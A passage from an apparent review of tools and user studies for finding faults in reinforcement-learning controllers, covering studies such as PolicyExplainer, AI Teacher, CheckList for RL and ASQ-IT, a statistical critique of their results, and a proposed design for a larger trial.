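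People often judge an update by watching the two versions instead. *Assessing Policy Updates* tested how well this works with 280 participants, after excluding 28 others who gave no relevant feedback or failed an attention check. In each of five rounds, participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its actions. The program then picked the pre-trained controller that best fitted their corrections, and they decided whether to keep it.

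A control group of 69 participants received only a notice and got every update automatically. The others saw the old and new controllers side by side, 62 of them on the board where they had given their corrections, 76 on a random board, and 73 on the board where the two controllers' scores differed most.

When an update lowered the average score over 18 test boards, participants who saw the most different board made the right choice 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected were right 42.0% of the time, although the researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse. Seeing the corrected board was more useful for judging an update's effect on that board. When an update was an improvement, people who saw the corrected board made the right choice for it 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the most different board.

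The paper attributes the 42.0% to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. That may be part of it, but an update can improve one board and still lower the average. In the control group, 74% of updates helped on the corrected board and only 65% on average. Someone who judged the corrected board accurately could therefore accept a harmful update without that bias. Either way, replaying the scene that prompted the repair is a poor test of the whole controller. Participants didn't seem to notice this, since they rated the two kinds of demonstration about equally satisfying.

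Choosing the board where the two controllers' scores differ most requires a reliable score. A program that has one can also report the average over all boards, which directly shows whether the new controller is better. A single board can mislead, since a new controller might gain 20 points there and lose 2 on each of the other 17, leaving it worse on average. If the reward was the fault, the old score can't be trusted, and it makes more sense to choose situations where the two controllers act differently.

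For planted faults, Rachum and colleagues propose a score for how much of the lost performance a repair restores:

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

Here P is performance on the task, and "clean" means the controller without the fault. If the broken controller scores 40 points on the task, the clean one 100 and the repaired one 85, the repair score is 45/60, or 0.75. To measure what an explanation tool contributes, they would subtract the repair score that the same coding agent reaches without the tool. If the agent reaches 0.6 without it, the tool's contribution is 0.15.

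They have published the design but no results yet. They expect some tools to make repairs worse by pointing to a real symptom that isn't the cause. The main score is limited to between 0 and 1, so a repair that lowers the controller from 40 points to 34 would score 0, the same as one that changes nothing. They therefore also plan to report the score without these limits, which would be −0.1 in this example.

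## Whether the tools help people find faults

Rachum and colleagues' proposed score would measure how much a tool helps a coding agent. But most of the tools are meant for people, who can misread an answer, ask the wrong question or stop looking too early. Studies with people can measure how often that happens, but those done so far have measured very different things.

### Four kinds of evidence

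The easiest evidence to produce is a demonstration, in which the tool's designers choose both the controller and the questions. The traffic-light study, for example, shows that a tool can return a useful answer, but not that someone other than the designers would have thought to ask the question.

Ratings add other users' opinions, but users may like a tool that hasn't helped them find any faults. Tests of understanding are stricter, because users have to predict what the controller will do or work out its aims. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) and *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) both report such tests. Passing one doesn't show that a user can find faults, because someone can predict when a car will brake without realising that it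 should brake sooner.

In a fault-finding trial, researchers check the faults that people report. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) had students write rules to catch faults in a game-playing agent. Amitai and colleagues planted a fault in a highway controller and had students search for it with ASQ-IT.

| Tool | Kind of evidence | Participants | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
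| Traffic-light switches | Demonstration | None | Nothing |
| Hayes and Shah's sentences | Demonstration | None | Nothing |
| Vizarel | Demonstration | None | Nothing |
| Generated states | Demonstration that exposed real faults | None | Nothing |
| PolicyExplainer | Ratings | 10 students, 3 HIV researchers | Hayes and Shah's sentences |
| Filtered sentences for robot teams | Test of understanding | 116 | Unfiltered sentences |
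| COViz | Test of understanding | 115 and 49 | Bar charts |
| Steered runs | Test of understanding | 30 | Ordinary runs and high-certainty moments |
| AI Teacher | Test of understanding | 24 | Examples chosen by a program |
| Contrastive decision trees | Test of understanding | 51 | Complete decision trees |
| CheckList for RL | Search for real faults | 7 | Nothing |
| ASQ-IT | Search for a planted fault | 13 | Fixed video summaries |
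| AgentStepper | Search for bugs in language-model agents | 12 | Conventional tools |

The three studies in which people searched for faults had 32 participants in total. AgentStepper had the clearest result, 60% success against 17%, but its users were debugging agents that write software, whose message history is already readable. Most of the repair studies started from failures that the researchers had already found.

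### What users say about PolicyExplainer

Mishra and colleagues compared PolicyExplainer with written answers from Hayes and Shah's program, which they adapted to the same three questions and gave a simple interface. Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used both tools, in varying order. The controller drove a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, picking up a passenger and taking them to a destination. With each tool, the students read three answers to each type of question and told the researcher when they thought they had understood.

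| Question | Average time with PolicyExplainer | Average time with written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 40 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Why not? | 59 seconds | 87 seconds |
| When? | 56 seconds | 56 seconds |

The averages leave out the attempts that students abandoned, so they make the written answers look better than they were. Students correctly interpreted every answer they finished, so the tools didn't differ in correctness.

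Mishra and colleagues report that students found PolicyExplainer's explanations easier to understand than the written answers. Eight students rated PolicyExplainer 7 out of 7 and two rated it 6, while nobody rated the written answers above 5, and their median rating was 2. Students also said that PolicyExplainer did more to increase their trust in the taxi. That is a doubtful advantage for debugging, because a clear explanation may also raise trust in a faulty controller.

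The students then had ten minutes to explore PolicyExplainer as if they supervised such agents at a company and had to report anything unexpected. This resembled a search for a fault, because one controller was the robot that carries only one box at a time. All ten students examined it and said the explanations helped them understand its behaviour. However, Mishra and colleagues don't report how many students noticed the one-box behaviour unaided, how long that took or how many harmless things they reported. The students also didn't try this task with the written answers.

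Three HIV researchers looked at the controller that chooses drugs and found PolicyExplainer easier to use than the written answers. A visualisation expert operated the interface for them, so their comments are weak evidence that a clinician could use it alone. One of the researchers suggested replacing the Q-values with confidence values.

### Predicting what the controller will do

AI Teacher, Qian and Unhelkar's tool, lets users arrange a scene and see which action a robot takes in it. It can also choose scenes for them, using a model of what they probably believe about the robot so far. Twenty-four people used it to learn about a rescue robot, a robot that drives through doors and a recycling robot. Each person learned about one robot from examples that an older program chose, about another from scenes they arranged themselves, and about the third from a mixture. For each robot, they saw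 25 examples and then answered 20 questions about what it would do next.

On average, participants got 75% of these questions right. How they had learned made no significant difference to their predictions (p = 0.17) or to how well they ranked the robot's objectives (p = 0.22), but it did affect how they rated the experience (p = 0.049). With the recycling robot, people who had used the mixture scored 90%, compared with 68% for those who had seen only the program's examples, though each figure comes from only eight people. The mixture also took its ready-made examples from AI Teacher's own program, so the higher score may not come from the freedom to ask questions.

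People who arranged all their own scenes did about as well as those who used the mixture. This suggests that users can often tell which situations they need to see, which is encouraging for query tools.

Many participants found the door robot hardest to understand, although it has only 400 states and the recycling robot has about 80,000. Qian and Unhelkar suspect that its behaviour was unintuitive, since it sometimes drives backwards. A fault is also behaviour that people don't expect, so high scores on ordinary behaviour may not carry over to faults. (Noticing that a robot is reversing may still be much easier than predicting when it will.)

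Tools could also help by showing users only how the controller differs from what they expect. Narayanan and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a maze. Participants memorised a simple rule for how a player named Alice moves. They then saw a decision tree for a different player and predicted that player's move from a marked square. The tree was either complete, with every branch ending in a move, or contrastive, with some branches ending in "same as Alice".

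The researchers recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions. The remaining 51 answered one question with each kind of tree for each combination of sizes. Small trees had four or five end points, and large ones had nine or ten.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Significantly faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
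| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Neither |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | Neither |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete tree |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete tree |

None of the differences in accuracy is significant, but each figure is based on only about 50 answers, so the study could easily miss a real difference of ten points. People were never significantly faster with contrastive trees, even when the trees were half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may take extra effort.

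This result is evidence against using contrastive trees to look up a controller's action. It is less relevant to debugging, because the researchers generated the other player's moves at random, so no move was a fault. A person looking for faults wants to know where the controller departs from the expected rule, and a contrastive tree marks those branches directly.

### Writing rules that expose real faults

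The agent in the study by Lam and colleagues plays a strategy game in which two sides buy buildings that produce troops and try to destroy each other's bases. Before each purchase, the agent predicts how the game would develop depending on what each side chooses. The tool, CheckList for RL, lets a user write a rule that these predictions should obey, then highlights the violations.

The agent's developers tried the tool on a game the agent had lost, in which it had predicted 103,520 changes of state. Bases can't regain health in this game, yet about a quarter of the predictions (26,540) showed a clear rise in the health of one enemy base. The agent also predicted 663 states in which a type of soldier was on the field but no building could have produced it. The developers suspected that the agent had trained too little with that type, which it rarely buys.

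Seven graduate students then used the tool for two hours, including a half-hour tutorial. They had taken a course in reinforcement learning but had never seen this agent or game. Together they wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged 98 to be sound, meaning that any violation is a real fault in the agent's reasoning. Another 12 were usually true, so a violation would need a closer look. The other 16 came from mistaken ideas about the game.

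This is good evidence that people can turn what they know about a task into checks on an unfamiliar agent. About two-thirds of the usable rules were new, rather than variations on the examples the students had received. Sixteen rules, about one in eight, were mistaken and could have led users to blame the agent for their own errors, which gives a rough idea of the risk of false alarms.

Lam and colleagues count rules, not the separate faults that the rules exposed. One student wrote 41 of the 110 usable rules, and many of those 41 checked the limits of similar variables. The study had no comparison group that looked for faults without the tool. The rules also test the agent's predictions rather than its actions, and some wrong predictions may not affect its choices. The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against simpler learned opponents.

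### Searching for a planted fault with ASQ-IT

The study by Amitai and colleagues had both a comparison group and a known fault. Its 13 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one course in artificial intelligence or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT. The other five used HIGHLIGHTS, which selects clips in advance from moments when the choice of action seems to matter most. This group could move back and forth through 40 clips but couldn't search. Amitai and colleagues assigned more people to ASQ-IT because they wanted to see how people used it.

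The researchers planted the fault by combining two controllers. One drove the car normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. The other, which was trained to hit other cars, then took over. Participants had to find what triggered the switch.

Participants first practised on a different fault, choosing its trigger from four options. Everyone in the ASQ-IT group got this right, and most found it easy. Next, all participants watched two clips of the car trying to hit other cars, heard what the fault was and suggested possible triggers. They then used their tool to check these suggestions and gave one answer.

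Participants earned 3 points for identifying the exact trigger, 1 for a partly correct answer and 0 for an unrelated one. In the suggestion task, they could also earn 2 points by including the exact trigger among several suggestions.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score for the suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean score for the final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Suggested the exact trigger | 2 | 4 |
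| Gave the exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Revised their suggestions | 6 | 1 |
| Clips watched in the final task, on average | 30 | 47 |

The interviews show how searching helped. One ASQ-IT user suspected that the trigger was being above another car, either in any lane or only in lane 2. They searched for clips of the car above another in lane 2 and saw it begin to lose control. They then searched for the same position in other lanes, tested whether being in lane 2 was enough alone, and concluded that the trigger was being above another car in lane 2. Another user began with an unrelated theory about the car falling behind in speed and found the exact trigger after nine queries and 72 clips.

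The HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't ask for a clip that would have shown which of two theories was right. Four of the five had suggested the exact trigger after the two clips, but three of those four dropped it for a more general answer. One user watched 59 clips and another watched 108, so both must have watched some more than once. One of them said that "watching the same behavior again and again" wouldn't make them more confident.

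Even with the ability to search, one ASQ-IT user became more confident in a partly correct answer, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. The tool makes this mistake easy. Someone who thinks being "above another car" causes crashes can search for that position, see several crashes and feel sure, without noticing that they all happened in lane 2.

### How strong the ASQ-IT result is

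Amitai and colleagues conclude that ASQ-IT has "a clear advantage" over HIGHLIGHTS in debugging, but the final answers alone don't establish this. Fisher's exact test on the counts in the published table, 4 out of 8 against 1 out of 5, gives a two-sided p of about 0.56, so a split at least this uneven would be common if the tools were equally good.

The study was also too small for this comparison. If ASQ-IT really raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, a trial with groups of eight and five would produce a significant result only about 6% of the time.

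The change in each person's score looks better for ASQ-IT, with an average rise of 0.88 points in its group and an average fall of 0.6 in the HIGHLIGHTS group. A gap this large appears in about 5% of the possible ways to divide the 13 changes into groups of eight and five. But that figure depends on one doubtful score. A HIGHLIGHTS user received 3 points for two suggestions, though the scoring rule seems to allow only 2. Changing that score to 2 raises the figure to 9%.

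The groups' unequal starting scores also exaggerate the contrast. Most HIGHLIGHTS users had already identified the exact trigger, so they had more room to get worse than to improve, while most ASQ-IT users hadn't and could hardly do worse. The change in scoring adds some noise, because anyone with 2 points for several suggestions had to choose one, and a guess could move them up to 3 or down to 1.

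The starting scores may not be a clean baseline either, because participants had already practised with their tools. The HIGHLIGHTS users based their suggestions on the kinds of triggers they had seen in the practice task. Three of the eight ASQ-IT users suggested other kinds of trigger, such as speed or changing lanes. Amitai and colleagues say that the groups are too small to tell whether the tools caused this difference.

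The choice of fault favoured ASQ-IT because users could select the exact trigger, "lane 2" and "above", from its menus with two clicks. No query could have expressed a trigger such as a speed above 100 km/h. Real faults may also be less abrupt than a switch to a controller that tries to crash. Participants knew that a fault existed and, in the scored tasks, what it looked like, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed it unprompted.

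HIGHLIGHTS is also a weak baseline for this task. Its users complained that clips often showed the moments just before a crash but not the event that had triggered the behaviour. The result therefore shows that being able to search helps somewhat, but not whether ASQ-IT's menus are better than filtering an ordinary log.

The paper's first author ran every session, asking questions and correcting misunderstandings about the tool. Amitai and colleagues accept that this probably influenced participants but reply that it applied equally to both groups. That reply is weaker because the first author had helped build one of the tools. The researchers say the sample was small because the interviews were long, and that they chose graduate students to stand in for developers. They also suggest that fixed summaries may be enough for someone who wants only a general idea of a controller, and that users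 could start with HIGHLIGHTS before asking their own questions.

### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would use faults that arose in training and that researchers have confirmed by experiment, such as a car braking on an empty road or Pong controllers following the opponent's paddle. Someone who doesn't know the faults should write the tool's predicates. The organisers can then choose eight faults, four that users can describe with the menus and four that they can't.

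The comparison group should get the same traces in an ordinary log, a spreadsheet with filters and a button to replay any moment. Engineers already have such logs, so a new tool is worth learning only if it works better. A program should assign people to groups at random, and someone with no stake in the tool should run the sessions. Both groups need equal training time.

Each participant would examine six controllers, four with a fault and two without, for up to 30 minutes each. Nobody would tell them which controllers had faults or what kind to expect. For each suspected fault, they would write down when it occurs and what the controller does wrong. A scorer who doesn't know which tool the participant used would check each description against runs the participant hadn't seen.

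People who give up have no finishing time, so an average would cover only successful searches and repeat the problem with the PolicyExplainer times. The organisers should instead compare the share of faults each group has found after 10, 20 and 30 minutes, counting every unsuccessful search as longer than 30 minutes.

The controllers without faults are there to measure false alarms. Without them, a tool that makes people suspicious of everything could look excellent. These controllers should be small enough to check completely, like traffic-light Agent 1 with its 256 states. Suppose 20 out of 100 controllers have a fault. With the tool, people find half of the faults and wrongly report a fault in 40% of the sound controllers, so they find 10 real faults and raise 32 false alarms. With the log, they find 30% of the faults and wrongly report a fault in 10% of the sound controllers, so they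 find 6 real faults and raise 8 false alarms. Whether finding four more faults justifies investigating 24 more false alarms depends on how dangerous a missed fault would be.

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

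independent attempts. The rates in the ASQ-IT study, 50% and 20%, give 36 per group. A searchable log should be harder to beat than fixed clips, so 50% against 30% is a safer assumption, and it gives 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, or 91 per group.

Each participant makes four attempts at finding a fault, but these aren't independent, because some people are better at it than others. If the correlation between one person's attempts is 0.3, the required number of attempts grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, to 173 per group. That takes 44 people per group, or 88 in total. The analysis should also allow for some faults being harder to find than others.

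A trial of this size could compare the tools overall, but it would be less precise for the four faults inside the menus and the four outside them. Within either set, it could reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more. Comparing the tools on each set is still worthwhile, because people with a convenient menu may spend their 30 minutes on the questions it offers. The tool could then make the faults its menu covers easier to find than they are in a plain log, and the others harder.
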